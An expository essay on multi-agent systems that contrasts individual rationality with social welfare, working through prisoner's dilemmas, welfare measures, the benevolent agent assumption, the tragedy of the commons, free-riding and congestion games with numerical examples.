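# Individual rationality and social welfare in distributed artificial intelligence: why self-interested agents fall short

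## What do "rational agent" and "social welfare" mean?

Distributed artificial intelligence is the part of AI research that studies several decision-making programs or machines acting in a shared environment. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) had in mind computers that route telephone calls, computers that balance the load on an electrical grid, and pocket assistants that arrange appointments with other people's assistants. Researchers call each of these decision-makers an agent. An agent is autonomous if it uses the information it has to choose its own actions, instead of carrying out a central controller's orders step by step. How much it benefits from an action usually depends on what the other agents do.

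The field took its standard model of a good decision-maker from economics, where a rational agent does whatever is best by its own measure. A group of such agents can still do badly, and sometimes every member ends up worse off than it would have been among agents of another design. Whether that counts against rationality itself, or only against the goals the agents were given, depends on how we define a few terms.

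### Payoff and utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), the record of a panel discussion, starts from the economists' definition that an agent is rational if it acts to maximise its utility. An agent that cannot be sure what will happen maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

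The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) works through a small case. Alice can go to a club, which is worth 100 to her, or see a film or stay home, each worth 50. Bob, whom she can't stand, lowers the value of the club by 90 or the film by 40 if he is there. Carol, a friend, multiplies the remaining value by 1.5 if she is there. Bob spends 60% of his evenings at the club and Carol 25% of hers, and each spends the rest at the film. Weighting each combination by its probability gives an expected value of 51.75 for the club, 46.75 for the film and 50 for home. So a rational Alice goes to the club, even though Bob is often there and Carol seldom is.

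The usual justification for describing what an agent wants with one number per outcome is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences meet a short list of conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the agent's options exactly as the agent does. One condition rules out cyclic preferences. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original item and less money.

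None of the conditions restricts what the preferences are about. Cristiano Castelfranchi stressed this on the 1998 panel, arguing that rational decision theory should be "just an empty shell", a method for choosing well given any motives. A designer can give an agent benevolence or concern for its group without making it less rational. Castelfranchi expected everyone to call this obvious and then forget it, so that people who adopted the mathematics of rational choice would also assume selfishness. He blamed economists and game theorists first.

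An agent's payoff is what an outcome is worth to it, leaving out any concern for others. Its utility is the quantity it maximises, which may include other agents' payoffs. A self-interested agent is one whose utility is only its own payoff. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Shoham and Leyton-Brown treat "payoff" and "utility" as synonyms, and they call an agent self-interested if it pursues its own view of which states of the world are good, which can include good things happening to others. That broad definition makes nearly every agent self-interested, so it becomes hard even to ask whether self-interest does harm, a question the narrow definition leaves open.

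### One prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff, and the second number is the second agent's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a version closer to computing. Two people share a network, and each can run either correct software, which slows down when the network is congested, or faulty software, which doesn't. If both run the correct software, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the faulty software, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the faulty software, that user has no delay and the other has a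 delay of 4 milliseconds. The numbers differ from those in the table, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each player's outcomes rank in the same order: defecting alone is best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and finally cooperating alone.

Suppose both agents are self-interested. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second agent defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for the first agent in both cases, so it is a dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. The same is true for the second agent, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Talking beforehand would not change this, because promises don't affect the payoffs.

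Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but each agent now maximises the sum of the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields a utility of 6 and defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, and these agents maximise utility just as strictly as the selfish pair did. Game theory puts utilities in the table, so by its convention these agents are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. But people who build agents have to choose the agents' utilities, and they can only write a table of utilities after making that choice.

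Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switched to cooperating by itself would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. No other outcome in the table is an equilibrium, because under mutual cooperation either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and a lone cooperator could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 the same way.

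An equilibrium doesn't require dominant choices. Suppose two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must choose the left or right side of the road. Neither side is best regardless of what the other driver does, but "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, and both are good outcomes. A stable outcome isn't always a good one, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is worse for both players than if they had both cooperated.

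Pareto optimality is the least contentious test of an outcome's quality. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection, the outcome that self-interested agents reach, is the only one in the table that is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation is better for both agents. The other three outcomes all pass, including the two in which one agent gets 5 and its partner gets nothing, since any change from those would leave the lone defector with less.

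### Adding up and looking at the worst-off

A test that approves of 5 and 0 as readily as of 3 and 3 leaves a lot undecided. To rank outcomes in which one agent gains and another loses, one needs a measure of social welfare, a number for how well the group as a whole is doing. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, define the two most common measures for agents that trade resources with one another. Writing uᵢ for what agent i's own share is worth to it (its payoff, in other words), they are:

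- utilitarian welfare: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- egalitarian welfare: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation ranks first on both measures, with a total of 6 and a worst-off agent at 3. Mutual defection, the equilibrium, has a total of 2. (The price of anarchy expresses such a gap as a ratio, here 6 to 2.) The two measures rank the remaining outcomes differently. A lone defection is better than mutual defection by the sum, with a total of 5, but worse by the egalitarian measure, because its worst-off agent gets 0 instead of 1.

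Mutual cooperation doesn't have the largest total payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, though some definitions require two cooperators to get more in total than a defector and its victim. That condition holds here, because the cooperators get 6 in total and the defector and its victim get 5. If an agent got 7 for defecting alone, both agents would reason the same way, but the total would be highest when one exploited the other.

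The best outcome can also differ between the two measures. Endriss and colleagues mention an earth-observation satellite funded jointly by several owners, whose agents negotiate over access to it. Suppose one schedule is worth 9 to the first owner's agent and 1 to the second's, and another is worth 4 to each. The first schedule has the higher total, 10 against 8, but the second is better for the worst-off agent, which gets 4 instead of 1. Endriss and colleagues think the egalitarian measure may suit the satellite best, since each owner expects a fair share. For electronic commerce between strangers, they prefer the sum, which reflects overall profit.

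They also observe that research on multi-agent systems usually takes the sum for granted. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for AI safety, still reports only how often models choose the actions with the highest total payoff, on the grounds that other welfare measures largely agree. Its exception is Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. In that game, the sum is often equally high when both players cooperate and when only one gives way, while the egalitarian measure is highest only when both cooperate.

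Endriss and colleagues call the choice of a social welfare formula a technical design decision when the society consists of software, whereas social scientists argue about it on ethical grounds. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead restates the older view from welfare economics, that any particular formula needs a value judgment. The older view seems right wherever agents act for people, because the agent that gets 1 belongs to someone.

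Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit means the same for every agent, which utility theory does not justify. If a function u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because the new numbers rank every option and every gamble as the old ones did. Multiplying the second satellite agent's numbers by ten therefore leaves its preferences unchanged, but the first schedule is now worth 9 and 10, and the second 4 and 40. The totals are 19 and 44, so the sum now favours the second schedule instead of the first. The worst-off agent has 9 under the first schedule and 4 under the second, so the egalitarian rule now favours the first schedule instead of the second.

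Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving several payments in different currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and 3 of another are better than 9 and 3, and Pareto optimality relies on this kind of judgment. Most other comparisons require the exchange rates. Dominance and Nash equilibrium don't, since they only compare an agent's payoffs with that same agent's other payoffs. We can therefore show that mutual defection is worse for both agents without adding their payoffs, because each gets 1 instead of 3, whatever the unit. Measuring the group's loss, a total of 2 instead of 6, does require a common scale.

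Designers can often use money or time as a measure of utility. Money is an imperfect measure even for a single person. Most people would take a sure sum of nearly a million over a 50% chance of two million, although the gamble pays slightly more on average.

### Two senses of "individual rationality"

So far, individual rationality has meant choosing the action with the highest expected utility for oneself. Economists also call an agreement or institution individually rational if nobody loses by taking part. To avoid confusion, we call this second property the participation condition.

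The two senses of "rational" can conflict. Suppose the agents in the prisoner's dilemma can sign an agreement to cooperate and will both defect otherwise. The agreement gives each of them 3 instead of 1, so it meets the participation condition. Yet if nothing enforces it, each agent's best action after signing is still to defect. An agreement under which one agent cooperates while the other defects fails the participation condition, because the cooperator would get 0 instead of the 1 it could get by not signing. Endriss and colleagues use "rational" in something close to this second sense when they describe negotiators that never accept a deal at a loss to themselves.

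### One designer or many

Agents' goals depend on who built them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish two kinds of research. In distributed problem solving, a single designer builds the whole system for an overall task and can shape every agent's preferences in advance. In multi-agent systems, the agents come from different designers or serve different owners, and no one can set all their preferences. Their example is two computers owned by the rival telephone companies AT&T and MCI, which exchange messages to balance their loads while each serves its own company's interests. In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) imagine one person's digital assistant coming from IBM and another's from Apple. "Multi-agent system" has since become the common name for the entire field, so the term does not always have this narrower meaning.

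The boundary is not sharp. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, try several ways of drawing it and conclude that an observer probably couldn't classify a system by watching it run. A single designer may make agents compete because competition improves the system as a whole, and agents with separate owners may help each other because they benefit from doing so. Early work in distributed problem solving assumed that agents were benevolent, meaning that they share the group's goals and help whenever another agent asks. Part of the field later gave up this assumption. Durfee and Rosenschein point out that even benevolent agents can duplicate work, or leave an important task unclaimed because the agents suited to it are busy with jobs that others could have done.

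The two drivers face a simple version of this difficulty, since they want exactly the same thing and can still crash. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a central planner can treat a game with a shared payoff as one large decision problem. Agents that learn independently cannot, because several joint actions may be equally good and nothing ensures that the agents will all choose the same one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such failures miscoordination, and use "conflict" for failures to cooperate that arise because agents' goals differ. They warn that making each AI agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

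A single designer is therefore partly responsible for a prisoner's dilemma between the agents. The designer wanted the 6 but gave each agent a utility that leads to the 2, and is free to write a different one. When the agents have separate owners, no one can do this for all of them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that a researcher can at best arrange the environment so that selfish agents benefit from behaving well, which they call a need for indirect incentives. In their account, such a system has no global notion of utility. An outside observer can still add up the payoffs, but none of the agents has any reason of its own to increase the total.

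## How did distributed AI researchers define rational action?

The first distributed AI systems consisted of agents that had no reason to refuse one another's requests. *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten* (Durfee, 1992), a short survey of the field, describes two ways these agents divided their work. In the Contract Net, a protocol for sharing tasks, an agent with a job it can't do alone announces the job to the network, collects bids from agents that could do it, and awards it to the most suitable bidder. Other systems shared results, which suits problems that are already spread out, such as monitoring a country's air traffic. Each agent works out a partial answer from what it can observe and passes it on, until the partial answers form a complete one. In DARES, a network of theorem-proving programs, each program started with some of the axioms and requested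 more from the others when it got stuck.

The Contract Net resembled a market, except that its bidders earned nothing. Durfee explains that designers generally assumed any agent that was able to do a task and not already busy would be happy to take it on, and that agents would volunteer information without expecting anything in return. Designers therefore had little use for a theory of what is rational for a single agent, and judged an action by whether it helped the system solve its problem.

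### The benevolent agent assumption

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named the benevolent agent assumption and argued against it. They wrote that virtually everyone in distributed AI had assumed agents whose goals are identical or at least don't conflict. This assumption left researchers with no way to handle conflicting goals, whether the conflict was total or, as is more common, partial.

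An automated secretary, for example, may have to arrange a meeting with another secretary while following its owner's wishes. Autonomous military vehicles from two allied countries may meet while pursuing different goals, and even enemy vehicles may both gain by delaying a fight. Rosenschein and Genesereth thought negotiation could also be useful among agents with a shared goal. Robots building a space station together will still run into small conflicts when one of them is low on fuel or a part drifts away.

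Their own model let agents make binding offers to one another and used payoff tables from game theory. In an account of early research at Hebrew University, Rosenschein describes this paper as the first AI work to analyse interactions among agents with game-theoretic techniques.

Some researchers still defended benevolence, and Durfee describes the dispute as it stood in 1992. Critics called shared goals contrived and argued that nobody can instil common goals in autonomous agents, so cooperation has to arise from selfishness. Defenders replied that the agents are artificial too, so a builder who wants common goals can simply put them in. That is a good answer for anyone who builds all the agents. The defenders also argued that even adversaries share some goals, since two opposing teams both want a fair competition. This argument is weaker, because the teams still disagree about who should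 win.

Shared goals don't guarantee compatible actions either. In Durfee's example, specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing all want to make a good, profitable car but disagree about how, because each interprets the goal using different knowledge and preferences.

### Why self-interest became the default

By the early 1990s many researchers were starting from a single agent and asking how it should act among others, given its goals, rather than starting from the problem the whole system had to solve. This approach suited agents with separate owners. The rival telephone companies in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example have no common goal for a designer to build in, and neither do a shopper and a shop. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, mentions BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that a number of CD shops banned, possibly because its aims didn't benefit any particular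 shop. A protocol that relied on those shops' willingness to help would have failed.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had also made selfish agents seem more promising by showing that cooperation can emerge among selfish players who meet repeatedly, and the mathematics was already available from economics. Moss's *The Cost of Rational Agency* examines a market designed by Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues at IBM, in which software agents trade news articles. The IBM team reasoned that economic mechanisms are arguably the best known way to reconcile the conflicting needs of billions of people. They cautioned, however, that software agents are not people and that the same mechanisms might not carry over automatically.

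In the IBM model, every broker and every consumer maximises its own expected utility. A source issues one article at each step and labels it with a single category. Brokers pay the source a fixed price, plus a charge for each consumer they tell about the article. Consumers pay the brokers for the articles they buy, and also bear the computational cost of deciding whether they want an article.

Moss objected that the team's model left out articles that belong to several categories, articles that repeat one another, differences among consumers, and the difficulty of judging what an article means. Moss suspected that including these would have made the utility functions intractable. The team had to use simulation to relax the assumption that each agent knows the state of the market and what every other agent is doing, and the results then depended on the starting conditions. Moss advised specifying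 the desired system first and then looking for agents that can function in it.

This complaint is more about maximisation than selfishness, because a broker that also took its customers' payoffs into account would face a harder calculation. But it suggests that selfish agents spread partly because they are the easiest maximisers to specify.

*AI Mediators* (2025) still describes agents as typically designed to maximise their stakeholder's utility, and calls it well known that interactions between such self-interested agents may lead to market failures.

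### Goals, utilities and assumptions about others

AI researchers had their own idea of rationality, which did not use utilities. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, proposed in the early 1980s that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell wanted to predict what a system will do from its knowledge and goals, without examining its program. People often predict each other's behavior this way. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect to see her there.

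Newell's principle has no notion of a best action. If two actions both reach the goal, either will do, and an action that serves two goals is preferable to one that serves only one. When the goals exclude each other, the principle may not determine which action the agent takes. Newell illustrated this with a short story by Frank Stockton in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will marry. We could know everything the princess knows and wants and still not know which door she chose. The principle can also fail in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section. An agent whose goal is a payoff of at least 3 has no action that it knows will succeed, because success depends entirely on what the other agent does.

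The economic principle does give an answer, because defecting is the dominant choice for a self-interested agent. Newell thought utility functions settle every choice by a kind of cheating, since someone has already written down a preference over every combination of outcomes. They leave out how goals and knowledge lead to action, which was what needed explaining.

Huhns (2003), in *Being and Acting Rational*, distinguishes logical rationality, which deduces actions from beliefs, from economic rationality, and adds a pragmatic kind that allows for the limits of computation. Logic helps little when several courses of action would reach the goal, or when the agent can't prove that any of them will. Economic rationality requires the agent to search through the outcomes of all possible sequences of actions, using probabilities that are hard to obtain. Both approaches also take time, and the agent's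 observations can go out of date before it acts. Huhns imagines a driving agent that stops at a junction, sees no other vehicles, and then spends several minutes looking for its map on the floor. When it finds the map, it deduces from its earlier observations that the road is clear and drives off.

Rosenschein and Genesereth tried to spell out what an agent may assume about the others, complaining that game theorists took such assumptions for granted. By their definition, a move is irrational if every payoff it could bring is lower than every payoff that some other move could bring. How many moves this rules out depends on whether the agent thinks the others might move at random, will move rationally, or have moves that are fixed in advance regardless of its own.

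In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 5 or 1 by defecting and 3 or 0 by cooperating, depending on the other agent's move. Since 1 is less than 3, the definition doesn't exclude cooperating if the other agent might do anything. The agent must also assume that the other's move is fixed before it can compare 5 with 3 and 1 with 0 and conclude that it should defect. Durfee describes a different assumption, that the other agents are just like oneself and will all take the same action. The only possible results are then 3 each and 1 each, so a perfectly selfish agent cooperates. Two copies of one program might reasonably assume this, but programs from different makers can't be sure they will act alike, so the usual argument for defecting applies to them.

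### Team rationality

In *Towards a Cooperation Knowledge Level For Collaborative Problem Solving* (1992), Jennings called individual rationality inappropriate for joint work. Newell had described computers at a series of levels, from electrical circuits up to knowledge and goals. Jennings proposed another level above these, where the system is the group and "team rationality" governs its behaviour.

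Jennings set out the details in a code of conduct he called joint responsibility. Agents that agree on a goal and a plan commit themselves to both. An agent may drop the plan if there is no longer a reason for one of the steps, if the plan wouldn't bring the result they wanted, if some step has become impossible, or if a member of the team has failed to do its part. It then has to try to tell the others that it is no longer committed, and why, so that they don't waste their effort.

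Jennings applied this to three programs that monitor an electricity network. One receives the alarms, another searches for the faulty equipment, and a third works out which area has lost power. If the first program finds that the alarms came from a passing disturbance and stops work without telling the others, they will go on searching for a fault that doesn't exist.

This program is not selfish. A maximiser whose utility was the group's result would also send the message if it could work out that the message was worth sending. A standing duty to inform the team removes the need for that calculation, which matters when each agent has only a partial and imprecise view of the network. Jennings also accepted that the new level ultimately reduces to the goals, actions and knowledge of single agents. Team rationality may therefore differ less from individual rationality than its name suggests.

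### The 1997 panel

Binmore and colleagues recorded a panel discussion held at a 1997 workshop. Among other questions, the panellists were asked who was right: Margaret Thatcher, who said that there is no such thing as society, only individuals, or J. B. Priestley, who said that we are members of one body and responsible for each other. Those who sided with Priestley had to explain how to reconcile his view with individual rational action.

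Castelfranchi thought both statements were ideology. His main point was that rational choice theory does not specify an agent's motives. He conceded that altruism might well make an agent less efficient, less adaptive or less competitive. It would also make the agent less rational in the economists' sense, which he thought had selfishness mixed into it, but the agent would be no less rational by its own standards.

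Castelfranchi also objected to the theory itself. An agent that maximises utility pursues whichever goals yield the most for its effort. He contrasted it with an agent that starts with a particular goal and looks for ways to achieve it, and he thought AI should model both. He and Rosaria Conte published a paper in 1998 on the limits of economic rationality for agents. Conte, who returned to the subject a year later, observed that agents sometimes refuse to give up one goal for another, even when the other offers a larger benefit after costs. Goals are often not interchangeable, and in those cases an agent can't choose by utility even if it has a preference order over them. This matters for software that acts on a person's behalf, since a program that books travel can't treat a cheap enough ticket as making up for a missed wedding.

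James Doran, who had interests in archaeology and anthropology and favoured experiments with simulated societies, agreed that a theory of individual rationality is insufficient. But he didn't want to replace it with a theory of social rationality, because he suspected that it would build in one culture's idea of what is rational. He preferred to find out from experiments which concepts were useful, and suggested roles, norms, collective ideology and "emotional energy" as candidates. In his view, whether agents should act in the interests of their society depends on who "we" are and what we are trying to achieve. Robots that collect pucks together are in a very different situation from people who are trying to live happily. This is sound advice for a single designer, who can decide what the system is for and choose the agents accordingly, but separate owners have no agreed answer to who "we"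 are.

Ken Binmore, the economist on the panel, rejected the idea that societies have properties that can't be explained in terms of individuals. He said that the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had proposed it, was "hopelessly wrong". According to Binmore, what Durkheim took for facts about society are mostly conventions that lead people to one of the many equilibria of the game they are all playing, and nobody can define an equilibrium without a theory of what individuals do. He thought Priestley was wrong because a workable society can't rely on people being saints. People respond to incentives, so only equilibria are viable in the long run. He thought Thatcher was wrong because a society is defined by the equilibrium that its history has taught it to operate. One could illustrate this with two countries whose drivers are equally self-interested but keep to different sides of the road,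 since nothing about the individual drivers explains which side they use.

### Is the fault in rationality or in the motives?

Binmore and Castelfranchi disagree less than they appear to. The agents' utilities determine which outcomes are equilibria, and for two agents that maximise the sum of the payoffs, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's rule that only equilibria last therefore allows for altruists. His other premise, about saints, excludes them, but it is a claim about what people are like, and programmers can choose their agents' utilities.

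However, the owner may not choose altruism. An agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs cooperates even with a self-interested agent, and gets 0 while the other gets 5. An owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff does better with a selfish agent, whichever kind it meets. A selfish agent gets 5 instead of 3 against an altruist, and 1 instead of 0 against another selfish agent. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over which motives to install. Castelfranchi could rightly reply that the altruistic agent is perfectly rational, but its owner would still get a lower payoff than with a selfish one.

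Better motives don't always help, even when a single designer can install them. Rosenschein and Genesereth discuss a game they call "best plan", in which two agents have exactly the same interests. The number in each cell is the payoff each agent receives.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses A** | 7 | 4 |
| **First agent chooses B** | 5 | 6 |

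Both agents can see that 7 is the best result. But an agent that expects its partner to choose B should also choose B, because it then gets 6 instead of 4. Both choosing B is therefore an equilibrium, and neither agent can improve the result by switching alone. Making the agents care about each other would not change this, since they already want the same results.

Two game theorists, Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, had assumed on common-sense grounds that players in such a game choose the better equilibrium. Rosenschein and Genesereth wanted programs whose behaviour is provably rational, so they needed an argument for that choice. They found that agents who can exchange offers will settle on the 7, given suitable assumptions about each other's offers. If two outcomes tie for best, a simple rule can break the tie, such as having the agent with the lowest name take the lowest-numbered action.

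Motives explain the failure in the prisoner's dilemma, at least when the agents take each other's moves as fixed, but they can't explain a failure in the best plan game. In that game, agents who each maximise can end up with either a good result or a worse one, because they lack a way to settle on the same plan. Conte's point about interchangeable goals is a real objection to describing every agent with a utility function, but it doesn't explain why groups do badly, because an agent that refuses to trade one of its goals for another may be just as selfish as one that trades them all.

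Huhns asked whether a group of individually rational agents will necessarily make the decisions that are best for the group, and looked to ethics for guidance. Under egoism, an agent should maximise its own good, while under utilitarianism it should maximise everyone's. Under duty-based theories, it must not endanger society's welfare at any step, whatever the final result. Rationality is a method for choosing well, and it can't be used to determine which of these theories an agent should follow. Huhns concluded that rationality alone is not enough to specify an agent's design.

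Huhns also noticed that although economic models are general in principle, the value functions that are tractable in practice essentially reduce an agent to acting selfishly. He gives no example, but IBM's brokers and consumers would serve as one. His observation bears on Castelfranchi's charge against the economists because, if Huhns is right, designers could build selfish agents without having a low opinion of altruism. An agent can often measure its own payoff, but it has to find out or guess what an outcome is worth to everyone else.

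### Two remedies

Castelfranchi told the 1997 panel that there are basically two ways to make autonomous agents sensitive to the collective interest. The first is to use outside incentives (prizes, punishments, redistribution of income, or money in general). His example is a tax on pollution. The agent remains selfish, but doing what the group needs is now in its own interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. With a fine of 3, defecting brings 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still brings 3 and 0. However, someone has to see who defected and be able to collect the fine.

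The alternative to monitoring or paying agents is to give them social motives such as sympathy, group identity or altruism, which a designer can build in or the agents can learn. Helping the group is then one of an agent's own goals, and the agent is willing to make sacrifices for it. But when the agents have separate owners, nobody can ensure that the whole group has these motives.

Collective arrangements don't remove this difficulty. Conte argued that coalitions, conventions and reputation neither imply benevolence nor restore it, and that agents need them precisely because other agents may not be benevolent. These arrangements are possible because agents depend on one another. One agent depends on another when its goal requires an action or resource that it lacks and the other has. Every trader in a market needs others to regard it as a possible partner, so a bad reputation would harm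 even a selfish trader.

Researchers have continued along both lines. *AI Mediators* favours intermediaries that shape the rules of the game, for example with payments or coordination signals, so that self-interested agents produce good results. *Socially Rational Agents* calls the usual decision-making function "solipsistic" and proposes a social rationality that weighs more than the individual's own needs. Castelfranchi observed that human societies use both incentives and social motives, and he wanted experiments to find out which works better in which domain, and why.

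## How can each agent's best choice be worse for all?

Whether incentives or social motives are the better remedy depends partly on how self-interested choices harm the group. Designers usually rely on what Jensen and Lesser (2002), in *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, call the local improvement assumption, which is that if some agents do better and the others' performance stays the same, the whole system does better. This is simple arithmetic when the system's performance is the sum of its agents' performances. But when an agent improves its own results, it often changes the results of others. Jensen and Lesser point out that one obvious way to guarantee the assumption is to make the agents unable to affect one another, but that would also remove the reason for having a multi-agent system.

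### Externalities and overuse

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that does not enter the agent's own payoff. For example, defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 3, but a self-interested agent ignores the partner's loss. It also ignores externalities that benefit others. It therefore tends to do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them.

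Jensen and Lesser imagine ten agents that share a processor with a capacity of 100 units. Switching between the agents' programs uses 2 units per agent, which leaves 80 units for useful work. Each agent gets 8, exactly what it needs. When an eleventh agent joins, switching uses 22 units and leaves 78. If the agents share those equally, each gets about 7.1. The newcomer gains about 7.1 units, but the other ten lose about 9.1 in total.

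A twelfth agent can reason the same way, and so can each one after it, up to the forty-ninth. With 49 agents, switching uses 98 units and leaves 2 for all of them to share, but the last to arrive still gets more than it would have by staying away. A fiftieth would gain nothing. The externality appears once the processor is full, so if nine agents were using it, a tenth could join without taking anything the others need.

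This is the tragedy of the commons, named after Garrett Hardin's 1968 paper about herdsmen who overgraze a shared pasture by each adding cattle. In *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, Turner (1993) warned that the same thing would happen in software, and that a resource is doomed when rational agents use it near its capacity. That describes the processor fairly well. Other resources just get slower as more agents use them, and the loss then depends on how steeply the delays rise.

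### Free-riding

Agents can also fail to contribute to something that benefits them all. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* describes the general form of the public goods game, in which each agent decides whether to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by some factor, and every agent gets an equal share, including those that paid nothing.

Suppose four agents each hold 1 unit and contributions to the pool are multiplied by 1.6. An agent that contributes its unit adds 1.6 to the pool but gets back only a quarter of that, 0.4. The remaining 1.2 goes to the other three agents.

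| Number of others contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Keeping the unit is better by 0.6 in every row, so self-interested agents all keep theirs and each ends up with 1. If all four had contributed, each would have had 1.6. A lone free-rider gets the most, 2.2, while the three contributors get 1.2 each. Those three are still better off than if nobody had contributed, so three agents would benefit from a binding agreement to contribute even without the fourth, though each would prefer to be the fourth.

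The size of the group matters as much as the factor. For each unit it contributes, an agent gets back the factor divided by the number of agents, so it does better by free-riding whenever the factor is above 1 but below the group size, according to EvoLudo. Among forty agents with the same factor of 1.6, a contributor would get back only 0.04 of its unit, though everyone would still get 1.6 if all contributed. Among four agents, the dilemma disappears once the factor exceeds 4. With a factor of 5, a lone free-rider gets 4.75, which is less than the 5 it would get by contributing but more than the 3.75 each contributor gets. A designer who keeps whichever programs score highest within their group could therefore end up with free-riders even where contributing is in each agent's own interest.

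Information can also be a public good. In a blackboard system, agents post their findings to a common store that all the others can read. Jensen and Lesser give this as a case in which an agent's work can help both itself and the group. But if posting takes effort and mostly benefits others, a self-interested agent will read without posting.

Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that public goods problems can arise even without selfishness, in systems designed for a single overall goal, because agents act on local information that may be uncertain or out of date. In the four-agent game, an agent that wanted the highest total would contribute if it knew that the others gained a total of 1.2, but it might reasonably conclude that contributing was a waste if it could see only the 0.4 that came back to it.

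### Clashing choices and poor equilibria

Two agents that want to avoid each other can still collide. Suppose each has a job to run on one of two identical machines, and a job takes as many minutes as there are jobs on its machine. On separate machines, both finish in 1 minute. If each agent picks a machine at random, they collide half the time, and the average time is 1.5 minutes. Random choice is still a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that expects the other to pick at random does equally well on either machine. When ten agents pick at random among ten machines, the average rises to 1.9 minutes, although all ten could finish in 1 minute.

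*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents in games of this kind do no better at the random equilibrium than they could guarantee themselves if the others were trying to collide with them. Making the agents benevolent wouldn't help, because random choice is also an equilibrium for two agents that both want the lowest total. Duplicated work has the same structure, with tasks in place of machines. The paper also shows that such equilibria are unstable. Once one agent begins to favour one machine, the second agent gains by favouring the other machine, so agents that learn from experience tend to settle on different machines.

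A poor equilibrium can also be stable. The following game comes from the same paper, with its adjustable number set to 100. Each cell shows the cost to each agent, so lower is better.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses A** | 101 | 100 |
| **First agent chooses B** | 1 | 101 |

If the first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, each pays 100. Either agent would pay 101 by switching alone, so they stay, though both would pay only 1 if they switched together. In the best plan game of the previous section, the poor equilibrium was worth 6 instead of 7. Here the difference has no limit, because any number above 1 can replace the 100.

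Piliouras and colleagues calculated that if learning agents start from a randomly chosen mixture of A and B, their expected final cost is at most twice the lowest possible, however large the number. This is reassuring for agents that start from scratch, but agents often don't. Jensen and Lesser describe lock-in, where each agent does better by conforming to what the others already do, so the starting conditions decide which belief or method prevails. A group can then settle on a method that is worse for everyone than another it could have adopted.

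### Ten jobs and two servers

In congestion problems, we can calculate exactly how much worse self-interest makes the outcome. Suppose ten self-interested agents each have one job to run on one of two servers. The first server always takes 10 minutes. The second takes k minutes when k jobs use it. An agent will move its job from the first server to the second if it would finish there in less than 10 minutes, so at least nine jobs end up on the second server. The tenth job takes 10 minutes on either server, so there are two kinds of equilibrium, with nine or ten jobs on the second server.

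With k jobs on the second server, the total time is k² + 10(10 − k) minutes. The table shows what happens as particular jobs move across.

| Job joining the second server | Minutes it saves itself | Minutes it adds for others | Total time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Sixth | 4 | 5 | 76 |
| Ninth | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| Tenth | 0 | 9 | 100 |

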